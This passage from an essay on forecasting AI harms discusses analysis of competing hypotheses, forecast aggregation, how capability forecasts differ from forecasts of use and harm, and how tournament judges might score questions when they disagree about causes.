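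Analysis of competing hypotheses seems like the natural way to choose between drivers. Richards Heuer developed it at the CIA to stop analysts from looking only for evidence that supports their favourite explanation. The analyst lists the explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then marks whether each piece of evidence fits each explanation. The analyst then favours the explanation with the least evidence *against* it. A report of a fake video might fit every explanation, in which case it shouldn't count for any of them.

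The trials have been disappointing. In 2008, Paul Lehner and colleagues found that the method reduced bias only among people without professional experience in analysis. In 2018, David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami tested it on 50 intelligence analysts, about half of whom had just learned the method. Those who had learned it were better at judging which information was useful, but slightly less accurate than the analysts who had no special method. Dhami and colleagues found in 2019 that analysts trained in the method often skipped steps, so a stricter version might do better.

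In the 2018 trial, simple arithmetic worked much better. The researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, then averaged them across analysts, which cut the average error by 61%. A group forecasting the main driver of a harm could do the same in a spreadsheet.

The evidence for breaking a forecast into parts is weaker than the method's popularity suggests. In *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (2024), people estimated how likely an adversary was to act. They then estimated its chance of success and the minimum chance of success it would need before acting, and could revise their first answer. Only 30% revised it, and among those people 12.8% of the inconsistent answers became consistent. The test measured whether people's answers agreed with each other, which doesn't show whether the answers were right.

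### Predicting capability is a different skill

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (24 October 2026), Todd scored 18 months of forecasts about AI. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054, but OpenAI published an AI-made solution to one of them in September 2026.

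Epoch AI found that the median forecasts in a survey about 2025 were mostly close to the actual results. For FrontierMath, the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where the median forecast was 20 points too low.

Warnings about AI misuse in elections mostly overstated the threat. Carr and Köhler wrote for the Munich Security Conference that AI disinformation campaigns had been "both less prevalent and less impactful than widely expected". Similarly, Todd's review found that most forecasters underestimated how quickly AI's capabilities would improve but were right that it wouldn't yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

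Someone who is good at predicting when a model will write a perfect news article can still be bad at predicting whether anyone will read it. Tournament organisers should therefore score forecasts of capability, use and harm separately, so that an excellent record on benchmarks doesn't count towards a forecaster's record on harm.

The crowds on the forecasting sites may have had some skill at predicting use and publicity. The five forecasts in the earlier table have an average Brier score of 0.10, compared with 0.50 for always guessing 50%. Adding the question about hacking the 2018 midterms raises the average to 0.15. But these are final forecasts, some made when the answer was nearly known, and six questions are too few to establish much. None of the questions tested whether the crowds could identify the driver of a harm.

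### When the judges disagree about the cause

If a candidate loses narrowly after a deepfake, a bad debate and a rise in petrol prices, careful judges could agree on all the facts and still name different causes. There would then be no clear way to score the forecasts.

Question writers often avoid this by asking what somebody will *say* about the cause. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) includes a forecast that a US regulator or exchange will attribute an abnormal stock move to AI agents trading for ordinary investors. That should be easy to check, and a regulator has data that outsiders lack. A losing politician has much more reason than a regulator to blame AI, as the mayoral candidate in Louisiana did when he blamed a deepfake. Other question writers put the causal claim into the resolution rules. In Manifold's *Will a deepfake impersonating a White House official*,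 the deepfake had to lead "directly" to a military incident involving US troops. The answer was no, so nobody had to decide whether a fake order followed by an officer's bad judgement would count.

A better approach is to give the judges a narrower task. For fraud, each judge could estimate how much less money victims would have lost if criminals' use of AI had stayed at its level of two years earlier. If one judge said $100 million and another said $1 billion, forecasters could see how far apart they were and which assumptions produced the gap. The judges should include people from opposing sides, who would agree on the method before anyone knew the result. The Forecasting Research Institute has brought together 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about the long-term risks of AI, so recruiting such a group is practical.

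If the judges remain divided, organisers can score each forecast against every judge's answer and take the average. Suppose three judges in the hotline case choose fraud and two choose election video. The confident forecaster then scores 0.84 (0.6 × 1.32 + 0.4 × 0.12), against 0.75 for the forecaster who gave every answer 25%. The gap is 0.09, down from 0.57 when fraud is the only accepted answer, which is fair when the judges can't agree.

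"We can't tell" has to be a separate verdict from "none of these", and it should cancel the question. If the two were combined, sceptics would score well whenever evidence was missing, which is most likely in cases like the Slovak one.

Judges can disagree even about whether and when an event happened. In the CruxBench study, an AI judge and human checkers agreed on this 92.6% of the time. They would presumably agree less often about why it happened. Organisers could test this by giving their judges a few past cases before the tournament starts. If five experts can't agree about what effect the fake calls had in New Hampshire, the organisers should settle for asking how many voters believed them.
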